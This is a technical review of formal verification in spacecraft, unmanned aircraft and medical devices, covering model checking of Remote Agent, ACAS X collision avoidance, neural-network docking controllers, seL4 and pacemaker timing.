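The team checked two requirements. The first was that every task releases its locks before it ends. The second was a temporal-logic formula:

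always (a locked condition fails → eventually every task relying on it stops)

SPIN found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The programmers said testing would probably not have found them. Each search took 20 seconds or less, but the team needed 12 person-weeks to turn about 3,000 lines of LISP code into a 500-line model by hand. They had no proof that their simplifications preserved every error, so SPIN could have missed others.

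One of the errors was in the daemon. Before going to sleep, it compared a count of recent events with the count it had stored earlier. If the two matched, nothing had happened and it could sleep. But if a condition failed after the comparison and before the daemon went to sleep, the daemon slept anyway and the failure went unnoticed. The Ames team recommended putting the comparison and the call to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks cannot interrupt.

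### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning, it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but operators noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two tasks that took turns signalling each other had both stopped.

| Step | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds no new signal and prepares to sleep | |
| 2 | | Sends the signal that the first task needs |
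| 3 | | Finds no new signal and goes to sleep |
| 4 | Goes to sleep, having missed the signal | |

Each task was now waiting for a signal that only the other could send. SPIN had found the same mistake, a gap between checking and sleeping, in the daemon two years earlier.

Testers had run the whole system for more than 300 hours on the flight testbed without seeing the deadlock, though their tests had exposed between 100 and 200 other bugs in 18 months. The testers did not control the order in which the tasks ran, and the deadlock occurred only if they ran in a very unlikely order.

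The 1997 check missed the error because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. The Ames team also aimed to evaluate model checking, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and lacked the resources to model the rest of the executive. The case is a good reason to repeat a check whenever the code changes, but few projects could spare 12 person-weeks each time.

After the failure, the Ames team tried to find the error without being told where it was. They received the code on a Friday. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to a second group without saying what they suspected. The second group modelled the lines in Java. By Sunday, a new tool, Java PathFinder, had translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock.

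The test was not completely blind, because the team had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and people in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. The experiment therefore shows that model checking can confirm a suspicion within days, but it is weaker evidence that the team would have found the error by searching the whole executive.

To keep their model small, they also made the event counter return to 0 after 2, which was risky because three new events looked the same as none. Havelund and colleagues later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as "the two counts match", and checked automatically that the simplification was sound.

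The Deep Space 1 team found the fault the same day and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run that Friday. They wrote a correction but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they considered the deadlock very unlikely to recur and had not tested the correction enough.

### Satellites flying in formation

Dennis and colleagues applied the AJPF model checker to software for a group of small satellites in low Earth orbit. A leader tells four satellites to form a line or a square, and each one requests a route to its position, follows it and then holds its place. Each satellite has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If the pressure in one line drops, the satellite switches to the other.

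The software had already passed tests in simulation, where a program called a "gremlin" broke hardware at chosen moments, and in a laboratory, where engineers pushed model satellites off course by hand. AJPF still found cases that the plans did not handle, such as a satellite abandoning a manoeuvre and then receiving a report that another thruster had broken, or repairing a thruster that then broke again. The researchers added plans for these cases.

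The table shows some of the properties they then proved.

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no faults, if planning and flying succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| If any thruster may break and planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 min |
| If only one thruster may break, every break is repairable, and planning, flying and repairs succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min |
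| A satellite reports that it is in position only if it believes it is | 472 | 3 min |
| If all four satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min |
| If all four respond, the leader's belief that they are in a square eventually gives way to a belief that they are in a line | 3,333 | 65 min |

Modelling faults made checking require much more computation. The researchers wanted to prove the third property with all three thrusters able to fail, but the model became too large to build in a reasonable time. They also left thruster faults out of the checks on the whole group of satellites, and assumed that none sent corrupted or malicious messages.

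Most of these proofs are about how the software responds when its surroundings behave as assumed. The first assumes that the satellite reaches its position whenever it follows a route, but whether it does depends on physics. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could guarantee this in practice, and suggest combining the proof with probabilities. None of the properties requires the satellites to keep a safe distance from each other as they change formation.

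One formula is also weaker than its description. The researchers say that the leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at once. But the printed formula only rules out assigning a satellite to all three positions, left, middle and right, so a leader that assigned one to just the left and the middle would pass. This may be a misprint, but a model checker cannot catch such a mistake because it checks only the formula it is given.

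### Docking with a neural network

In 2024 Mandal and colleagues verified neural networks that steer one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. The model has four state variables: the position (x, y) of the moving spacecraft relative to its target, and its velocity in each direction. A dot means a rate of change, and two dots mean an acceleration:

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + Fᵧ/m

The spacecraft has a mass m of 12 kilograms, and its thrusters can exert a force F of up to 1 newton along each axis. The value of n is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. The terms containing n describe how the two spacecraft drift relative to each other because their orbits differ slightly. Within 10 metres of the target, a thruster at full force produces more than 150 times the acceleration that these terms do, so the spacecraft moves almost as if only its thrusters acted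 on it.

The spacecraft has to enter a square 0.7 metres wide around the target without exceeding a speed limit that depends on its distance d:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2nd

The speed limit is about 0.51 metres per second at 150 metres and 0.22 at 10 metres. One thruster at full force would accelerate the spacecraft from rest to 0.2 metres per second in 2.4 seconds, so a network that learns to move the spacecraft quickly will soon exceed the limit.

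Before attempting any proofs, the researchers trained networks of several sizes and simulated each one 4,000 times. The spacecraft started at rest, up to 10 metres from the target along each axis.

| Units in each hidden layer | Runs within the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
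| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

All but the smallest network docked in at least 99% of runs, but the share of safe runs ranged from 5% to 100% and did not rise steadily with network size. The smallest network was probably safe because it hardly moved. Even if a network had no failures in 4,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300, at 95% confidence.

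Mandal, Amir and colleagues had to simplify the task before they could prove anything, as they report in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024). The spacecraft originally started up to 150 metres away, and its controller had two layers of 256 units. They reduced the starting distance to 5 metres and the layers to 20 units each. They also stopped giving the network the spacecraft's speed and current speed limit as separate inputs, because these might encourage irregular paths that are harder to verify.

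With this simpler controller, they used k-induction, which analyses several consecutive steps from an arbitrary state, to prove that the spacecraft eventually docks. The proof did not establish that the spacecraft obeys the speed limit. They could not get the guarantees they wanted from several methods that compute the set of reachable states.

The researchers used certificates, which assign each state a number that falls until the spacecraft docks, to prove both requirements. The spacecraft started inside a square and had to stay within a larger one that extended 1 metre further on each side. Single certificates worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but at 4 and 5 metres all five attempts exceeded the 12-hour limit. The researchers then joined several controllers and certificates in sequence.

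| Farthest start along each axis | Certificates in sequence | Shortest total time | Successful attempts at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1 | 1.2 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 3 m | 1 | 1.0 hours | 2 of 5 |
| 5 m | 2 | 1.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 7 m | 3 | 2.5 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 9 m | 4 | 3.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 11 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

The times are somewhat low because they count only the fastest of five attempts at each stage. The largest starting region is 22 metres wide and covers less than 1% of the area within 150 metres of the target. Still, the sequence gave a guarantee about both docking and speed, which no number of simulations could have given.

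### The docking problem in 2026

A docking controller of the original size is still unproved. None of the six tools that Akinwande and colleagues compared could verify one.

Wang and colleagues verified a controller with layers of the same size, but proved much less about it. They used a conventional controller for most of the steering and added a neural network that makes corrections. They proved that an unexpected disturbance causes a deviation in position and velocity at most 1.23 times as large as the disturbance, even if each thruster is up to 5% stronger or weaker than intended. They measure both the disturbance and the deviation by squaring the size at each one-second step, adding the squares and taking the square root.

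For example, an unexpected push of 0.1 newtons lasting nine seconds has a total size of 0.3, so the spacecraft can never be more than about 0.37 metres from where it would otherwise have been. This bound is useful for planning margins, but it doesn't show that the spacecraft docks or obeys the speed limit. The equations also put no limit on thrust, so the proof may not apply if the controller commands more than the thrusters can deliver.

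Another response is to use AI only to design the controller. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) had language models propose the numbers in both a simple docking controller and its certificate. The controller multiplies positions and velocities by fixed constants, so the spacecraft does not need to run a language model or a neural network.

The certificate is a sum of squares and products of the state variables. To check it, a program has to show that expressions such as 2x² + 2xy + 3y² are never negative. It can do so by rewriting this one as

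2(x + y/2)² + 2.5y²

Both terms are squares multiplied by positive numbers, so the result cannot be negative. The program uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors and runs in milliseconds. For the best designs, the researchers also generated proofs that the proof checker Lean verified. Nobody has to trust the language model, because a bad proposal fails the check.

In one docking experiment, a search that checked for certificates along the way and kept certified designs found new ones in every run. The same search without that rule found none. Researchers later looked for certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the unverified search and found only two. This is strong evidence for designing a controller and its proof together, at least for controllers and certificates of this simple form.

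The case for using language models is weaker. The two best models beat standard design methods on docking, but a conventional optimiser that chose certificates with the same aim did about as well. The docking proofs cover starting positions only a little over a metre from the target, compared with the 11 metres that Mandal and colleagues reached with neural networks.

The results can also depend on how the model divides time into steps. For another task, pursuing a spacecraft that tries to escape, Jain and colleagues found that the ranking of the best controllers changed when they calculated motion between steps more accurately.

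### Learned controllers in orbit

The teams that have flown learned controllers since 2025 relied on simulation, testing and safeguards rather than proofs like these. InnoCube's team used simulation and a program that could switch the network off. The team that flew a controller on the space station robot Astrobee simulated it and then tested it on the ground.

These safeguards were reasonable for short experiments. InnoCube was only turning, with no other spacecraft nearby to hit, and Astrobee is a small robot that moves slowly inside a station with people on board. Remote Agent had a similar safeguard, as a single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could disable it.

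The flights show that a network trained on a simulated spacecraft can control a real one, but they provide little evidence about reliability. By the formula for failure-free tests, InnoCube's nine-minute manoeuvre in October 2025 could rule out only failure rates above about 20 per hour. A docking controller would need much stronger evidence, because a single failure could destroy two spacecraft.

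### What space agencies require

Space agencies mainly ask for reviews, analysis and thorough testing. The 2022 edition of NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, requires tests of safety-critical code to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a satellite switches fuel lines when the pressure is low or a thruster reports a fault, testers need three cases: neither condition holds, only the first holds, and only the second holds.

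This standard catches many mistakes in individual decisions, but it would not necessarily have caught Remote Agent's deadlock. The faulty code checked whether a counter had changed. Two tests, one with the counter changed and one with it unchanged, would have covered that decision completely, but the deadlock occurred only if a signal arrived just after the check.

The European standard for space software quality assurance, ECSS-Q-ST-80C, lets suppliers choose whether to use formal proof. It lists formal proof as one possible measure for critical software, along with others such as full code inspection and independent testing.

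Formal proof is still uncommon in flight software, and the best-known examples cover only selected parts of the software or limited properties. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used SPIN on parts of the Curiosity rover's software, including the file system for its flash memory. In 2008 the Astrée tool proved that a version of the docking software for Europe's Jules Verne cargo spacecraft contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero. The proof did not rule out the spacecraft approaching the space station too fast.

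## What has been verified in unmanned aircraft?

Regulators approve an airliner and license its pilot separately. An autonomous drone has no pilot on board to follow the rules of flight, so its manufacturer has to show that the software will follow them.

### Three Rules of the Air

In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, checked a drone's decision-making program against three of the British Rules of the Air:

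- When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The model contains four programs. An executive makes the decisions, a sensor unit reports approaching aircraft, a navigation manager asks for changes of heading, and air traffic control grants or refuses permission to taxi. The model has no physical world, so the sensor unit and the navigation manager send their messages at arbitrary moments, and the model checker SPIN tries every possibility. The three rules became:

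always (object approaching → direction is right)

always (changing heading, near aerodrome, not told otherwise and no object approaching → direction is not right)

always (taxiing → clearance received)

SPIN proved each formula in milliseconds. The second formula includes an exception for approaching objects, which is not in the written rule. Without it, a drone that met another aircraft head-on near an aerodrome would have to turn both left and right. The exception resolves this conflict sensibly, but the researchers had to interpret the rules to add it.

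They then rewrote the executive as a belief-and-goal agent with 44 plans. The model checker AJPF took minutes or hours to check each rule instead of milliseconds. It also found an error the researchers had planted, which made the drone begin a right turn to avoid another aircraft and then turn left to follow its route.

The proof of the first rule does not establish that the drone will turn when its sensor raises an alert. In Webster and colleagues' printed plan, the program stores the belief "object is approaching" only after it has stored "direction is right". The formula therefore detects a drone that starts to avoid another aircraft and then turns back. But a program that ignored the sensor's alert would never store "object is approaching", so it would pass the check without turning at all.

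A good pilot sometimes breaks the first rule, because turning right would increase the risk of a collision if the other aircraft has started to bank to its left. The researchers added plans that turn the drone left if the other aircraft intends to go left, and right if it intends to go right or its intention is unknown. They had to replace the original formula with one for each case, and they proved all three with AJPF. The model does not include a second aircraft that responds to the drone, so it cannot show whether two drones with these plans might dodge into each other.

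The study did not cover most of the rules. They run to about 15,000 words, and some depend on what is likely or what another pilot intends. Webster and colleagues also left out rules with specific heights and distances because their model included neither. They represented "told otherwise" as a single true-or-false statement, although the phrase could refer to ground signals, the traffic pattern or a controller's instruction.

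The first proofs also assumed a perfect sensor. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer report on the study by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, models a sensor that recognises a head-on aircraft 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, a drone with this sensor has a 64% chance of missing at least one required turn in 20 encounters.

### Where it is safe to climb

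Whether a manoeuvre prevents a collision depends on distance, speed and time, none of which appear in these formulas. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) includes all three. ACAS X is a family of systems that the FAA developed to succeed TCAS, with versions for airliners and for unmanned aircraft. The paper covers the airliner version, which tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

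ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of scores. An optimisation program computed the scores from a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for near-collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot. A near-collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table was too large to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues worked out where each piece of advice is safe, then compared the result with the table.

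Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The model assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, or more. The slowest permitted climb is a curve that steepens until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet per minute, followed by a straight line. An intruder that stays far enough below this path is also safe from a pilot who climbs faster. The advice is therefore safe if

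for every time t ≥ 0: |r − ct| > 500 or h < p(t) − 100

Here r is the horizontal distance in feet, c is the closing speed, and h is the intruder's initial height above the aircraft. p(t) is the height the aircraft has gained relative to the intruder by time t on the slowest permitted climb.

The table shows how early the advice has to come when two aircraft are flying level at the same height and approaching head-on at a closing speed of 800 feet per second.

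| Pilot's response | Time needed to climb clear | Horizontal distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs at once | 5.6 s | 4,900 ft |
| Flies level for 5 s, then climbs | 10.6 s | 8,900 ft |
| Accelerates downwards at *g*/3 for 5 s, then climbs | 29.7 s | 24,300 ft |

The last row is so demanding because the aircraft first has to recover from a dive. Jeannin and colleagues include this case because a pilot may be manoeuvring when the advice arrives.

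They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that this condition prevents near-collisions if the aircraft start in a safe position. In each cycle of their model, ACAS X keeps its current advice or issues new advice that passes the test, the pilot chooses any permitted acceleration, and the aircraft move. The cycle can repeat any number of times.

The formula is awkward to compute because it covers every future time. The researchers therefore worked out the boundary of the safe region by hand, as a series of curves and straight lines, and proved that this description is equivalent to the formula. A computer can then check a position with simple arithmetic.

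*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that finds such boundaries automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reduces the work further by deriving the safety theorem for the explicit boundary from the theorem for the original formula.

The proof assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, that neither aircraft turns, and that the intruder keeps a constant speed and direction. It also assumes that the pilot obeys collision-avoidance instructions, which one crew at Überlingen did not do.

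### Comparing the proof with the real table

The table contained 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. The researchers checked them all and counted a counterexample wherever the table's advice failed the test but other advice would have passed. They found about 15 billion counterexamples, which was 2.3% of all combinations if the pilot took three seconds to react and 2.4% if the pilot reacted at once.

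The other 97.7% were not all safe, because they included points where no available advice would pass. The percentage also depends on which points are counted. In a fuller analysis, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) again found about 15 billion counterexamples, but searched only the roughly 196 billion points where no earlier advice was in force, so the share was nearly 8%.

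In one counterexample, the two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the other aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both continue, they pass about 1,000 feet apart. But the table advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and the intruder descends to within 67 feet of that height as they pass.

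This behaviour was largely due to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers set out to correct. They had also found the behaviour independently through simulation.

Many other counterexamples were false alarms. The test assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, but ACAS X can issue new advice every second. It often starts with mild advice so that it doesn't disturb the pilot unnecessarily. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later correction, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

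These are more worrying because a later instruction may come too late to prevent a near-collision. In one, two descending aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, and the table's advice is to keep descending. By the time a second instruction could take effect, seven seconds later, neither climbing nor descending faster would reliably keep them apart. An immediate instruction to climb would have done so.

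The number of counterexamples is a poor measure of danger. It can fall when pilots respond more slowly, because dangerous points where no advice could help are not counted. The researchers also did not estimate how often aircraft would reach the counterexample points.

The comparison was also a very thorough test of the table, not a proof. When a situation falls between the points listed in the table, ACAS X blends the scores of the neighbouring points and can give advice that none of them would give. The comparison left out the adjustments ACAS X makes to its scores near the ground and when coordinating with other aircraft. It was useful mainly for finding cases that the developers could study and turn into tests.

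### An intruder that changes course

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game in which one player tries to avoid a near-collision and the other may do anything within stated limits. Intruders do not normally try to hit other aircraft, but a confused pilot might make the worst possible move by accident.

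The proof requires the intruder to be less manoeuvrable than the aircraft avoiding it. Suppose both start in level flight at the same height, then the intruder accelerates upwards at *g*/8 and the other aircraft at *g*/4. The vertical gap reaches 100 feet after about seven seconds, compared with five if the intruder stays level. If the intruder could also accelerate at *g*/4, climbing might never open a gap.

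Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, from suitable starting positions, the aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision. Their proofs cover intruding aircraft that change their vertical speed and, in one model, their horizontal direction. The pilot or autopilot still has to choose the right manoeuvre.

### Neural networks in place of the table

ACAS Xu, the version for larger unmanned aircraft, can advise turns. Its table took up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some onboard computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it. Together, the networks take up about 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

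Each network has 300 units in six layers. It receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* gives one example: a network should not raise an alert about a distant intruder that is much slower than the drone. The standard set of 186 problems applies four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each.

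Kaulen and colleagues report that the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The 2025 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem, and by 2026 the leading tool could settle all 186 problems. Verification is now much faster, but ACAS Xu has become a fairly easy test.

The properties also concern only one piece of advice at a time, so they do not rule out advice that alternates between left and right until the drone has no room to turn. The networks were research prototypes, and the ACAS Xu standard published in 2020 uses tables instead.

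### Staying well clear

A drone should normally turn away long before it needs emergency advice. Pilots of crewed aircraft have to "see and avoid" others and stay "well clear" of them, but a drone's software needs a numerical definition. For larger drones, the usual definition has three parts. Two aircraft are no longer well clear if

- they are less than 450 feet apart vertically,
- their current courses would bring them within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally, and
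- they are already within 4,000 feet horizontally, or a measure of the time left is below 35 seconds.

The measure of time is (r² − 4,000²)/(rc), where r is the horizontal distance in feet and c is the closing speed in feet per second. If two aircraft at the same height approach head-on with a closing speed of 300 feet per second, the measure falls to 35 seconds when they are about 11,850 feet apart, about 40 seconds before they would meet. A simple limit on r/c would let aircraft with a low closing speed get much too close to each other.

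NASA researchers led by César Muñoz developed DAIDALUS, software that applies such definitions. It calculates whether a drone will lose its separation from another aircraft, and which headings, speeds and climb rates would prevent this. The researchers proved the core algorithms correct with the theorem prover PVS. They also proved that two aircraft with the same data always compute the same answer about whether they are well clear, and that with suitable thresholds they stop being well clear before TCAS would issue either crew an instruction to climb or descend. If the order were reversed, a drone might keep a legal distance and still trigger emergency manoeuvres in an airliner.

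These proofs cover the mathematical version of the algorithms. The NASA team tested the C++ and Java programs against that version on a large set of encounters, which is weaker than proving the code correct. The predictions assume that the other aircraft keeps its current velocity, so the software has to repeat them as new measurements arrive. DAIDALUS became the reference software for the US detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365, in 2017.

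### A helicopter under attack

None of these proofs would help if an attacker took over the computer running the software. Between 2012 and 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS to make vehicles harder to hack. Its engineers worked first on a small quadcopter and then on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself.

The helicopter's mission computer ran on seL4, a small kernel, which is the program that controls other programs' access to memory and devices. Researchers had proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires and that, if engineers configure it correctly, one program cannot alter another's memory without permission. The engineers used seL4 to separate critical functions from unverified software, such as the camera program.

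In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional attackers control of one of these unverified parts and six weeks to reach the rest. They could crash that part, but they could not get out of it. During a flight in Arizona in February 2017, malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter's computer. Some less important functions failed, but the helicopter completed its route and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

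A failed attack is weak evidence by itself, since another team might have succeeded. The proof is stronger evidence because it covers every program that tries to break out by issuing commands to the kernel. But it assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not show that the flight-control software steers well. An attacker who broadcast false satellite-navigation signals could give the helicopter a false position without breaking into any program.

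### Every arrangement of obstacles

The proofs so far concern encounters with other aircraft and attacks on the computer. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, a 2026 study of whole missions by Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, examines whether a drone with fixed rules can complete its mission under every arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones within stated limits.

The drone moves between the cells of a three-dimensional grid, and each move uses the same amount of battery charge. Obstacles are boxes standing on the ground, and no-fly zones are rectangular areas that apply at every height. The drone flies towards its destination, climbs if an obstacle blocks the next cell, and moves sideways if a no-fly zone does. If its next move is impossible, the mission fails.

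The researchers leave the position and size of each obstacle and zone as unknowns. The solver Z3 then searches for values that make the mission fail. If it proves that none exist, the mission succeeds in every arrangement within the limits. With the published ranges for obstacles away from the route, four obstacles and four no-fly zones can be arranged in about 2.5 × 10³³ ways, and a single query checks all of them.

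The researchers tried one to four obstacles and one to four zones on five grid sizes, allowing up to four hours for each size. Some queries placed the obstacles and zones away from the drone's route, and others placed them on or near it.

| Cells along each side | Away from the route: proofs | Longest time | Near the route: violations found | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39,050 | 1.8 s | No comparable count | 0.4 s |
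| 50 | 18,088 | 4.6 s | No comparable count | 0.5 s |
| 75 | 7,908 | 7.4 s | 4,861 | 2.2 s |
| 100 | 3,643 | 9.6 s | 3,526 | 2.3 s |
| 125 | 2,285 | 16.4 s | 2,379 | 3.0 s |

The times are impressive, and only a handful of queries exceeded the ten-minute limit. But the proofs show little about how well the drone avoids obstacles. In the example that Ul Ain and colleagues explain, every obstacle and zone lies beyond the drone's path, so the drone never needs to avoid anything. That proof also covers only 30 steps, enough for the drone to cross at most 30 of the grid's 100 cells in any direction. Where obstacles could lie near the route, the solver found arrangements that broke the requirements.

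In one of these violations, the drone reportedly enters a no-fly zone on its route, but under the printed rules it should step aside or declare a failure before entering. The program that the researchers checked may therefore differ from the rules in the paper.

The model also leaves out speed, wind and moving obstacles, and it checks safety only at the cells where the drone stops. A drone moving diagonally between two safe cells could therefore clip the corner of a building. The method can quickly test a plan for obvious conflicts before engineers build a more detailed model.

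### What regulators accept

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, already accept formal proof for conventional software. Both recognise DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, DO-178C. The supplement explains how manufacturers can use proof in place of some reviews and tests. Manufacturers have to show that their method is sound and justify every assumption, and they still have to test the software on the aircraft's own computer. Airbus was using proof on an airliner before the supplement appeared. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, it proved properties of significant parts of the A380's flight control and guidance software.

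Neural networks do not fit this system well because DO-178C requires engineers to trace code back to the requirements it implements, and nobody can trace an individual weight in a network to a requirement. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a separate standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, which was still a draft in 2025. The drafts deal with networks that finish training before they enter service, so they do not cover aircraft that continue to learn in flight.

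EASA has gone further than the FAA in setting out what it expects. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning lists formal methods as one way to show that a network is stable and behaves as intended. In November 2025 it proposed detailed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, with comments open until early 2026. The FAA's 2024 roadmap recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that keep learning from those that do not.

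Manufacturers are already preparing evidence of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe three networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. One type of property requires the estimate to stay nearly the same if sensor readings change slightly. Another requires it to move in the right direction as the readings change. This is a sensible early use because the networks do not steer the aircraft, though a wrong estimate could delay maintenance.

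For a learned component that steers the aircraft, runtime assurance may be easier to approve. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, covers this design for any complex function. The function then needs less evidence, but the manufacturer has to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch to the backup to a level that matches the risk. The standard describes an accepted engineering practice, and meeting it is not by itself permission to fly.

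## What has been verified in health care?

A proof about a medical device usually needs a model of the patient, and patients are harder to model than aircraft. Two aeroplanes of the same type respond to their controls in nearly the same way, but two people may need very different doses of insulin, and each person's needs change during the day. Drugs also act slowly. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, note that infused insulin acts most strongly after about two hours and can keep acting for seven, so a controller cannot quickly correct an overdose.

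Published models of how the body regulates glucose have between two and 19 variables. The smaller models are easier to verify but leave out more of the body. The same difficulty affects other fields. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers often have no accurate model of a system, or have one too simplified or too complex to use.

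### Pacemakers

A pacemaker is one of the easier devices to verify because its job is mostly timing. The heart's upper chambers, the atria, normally beat just before the lower ones, the ventricles. A dual-chamber pacemaker detects beats in both and sends an electrical pulse when one is late.

Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, modelled such a device from the manufacturer Boston Scientific's descriptions. They represented the pacemaker and the heart as state machines with clocks. The heart model could beat at any moment within a chosen range, which the researchers could make unlimited. They used the model checker UPPAAL to prove two requirements:

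- The ventricles never go more than 1,000 milliseconds without a beat, so the heart rate never falls below 60 beats per minute.
- The pacemaker never paces the ventricles within 400 milliseconds of their last beat, so it never drives them faster than 150 beats per minute.

They then added a feature called mode switching. In some abnormal rhythms the atria beat very fast, and a pacemaker that follows them drives the ventricles too fast as well. With mode switching, the pacemaker stops following the atria once it has detected enough atrial beats less than 350 milliseconds apart.

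The new feature broke the first requirement. When the pacemaker started following the atria again, it timed its next pulse from an atrial beat instead of the last ventricular one, so the pulse could come up to 150 milliseconds late. The feature could also fail to work. To filter out noise, the pacemaker ignores atrial signals for 50 milliseconds after each ventricular beat, so it can miss an atrial beat. If the atria beat every 180 milliseconds and it misses one, it records a single interval of 360 milliseconds, which counts as slow. If this happens often enough, the pacemaker never switches.

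A pacemaker can also cause a fast rhythm in a healthy heart. Suppose an early ventricular beat sends a signal backwards that reaches the atria 200 milliseconds later. The pacemaker registers this as an atrial beat and schedules a ventricular pulse for 150 milliseconds later. The upper rate limit delays the pulse until 400 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat, but the pulse then sends another signal backwards, and the cycle repeats. The heart can stay at 150 beats per minute while the patient rests, even though every pulse satisfies the second requirement.

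Jiang and colleagues used UPPAAL to check whether this rhythm, known as endless-loop tachycardia, could continue for ever. At first UPPAAL found no endless run, because in the heart model a ventricular beat could not cause an atrial one. When the researchers added conduction between the chambers, UPPAAL found an endless run. They then added a correction based on Boston Scientific's, which ignores atrial signals for 500 milliseconds after eight suspicious cycles, and UPPAAL no longer found one.

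Doctors already knew about this rhythm, so the researchers knew what to add to the heart model. They would have missed an unknown rhythm if its mechanism was not in the model. They simplified the correction because UPPAAL could not store earlier clock readings for comparison. They also checked only one set of typical settings, although doctors can adjust the settings for each patient.

### How detailed should the heart be?

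A very general heart model covers every signal that a pacemaker might receive, but it can also produce counterexamples that no real heart could. In a journal version of the pacemaker work, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices With Model Abstraction and Refinement*, researchers refined the heart model by hand whenever this happened. *Automated Closed Loop Model Checking of Implantable Pacemakers* replaces manual refinement with a tree of models. The root model allows every possible input, and those further down represent particular heart conditions. When the checker finds a violation, it looks for the most specific model that also produces it, so that a heart specialist can judge whether it could happen in a patient.

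Defibrillators need more detailed heart models than pacemakers because they analyse the heart's electrical signals as well as the timing of its beats. According to *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015), the most realistic whole-heart models are too complex for formal verification, while timed models like the one in the pacemaker study cannot produce the signals a defibrillator analyses. The paper uses an intermediate model that divides the heart into simple cells, each of which can activate its neighbours.

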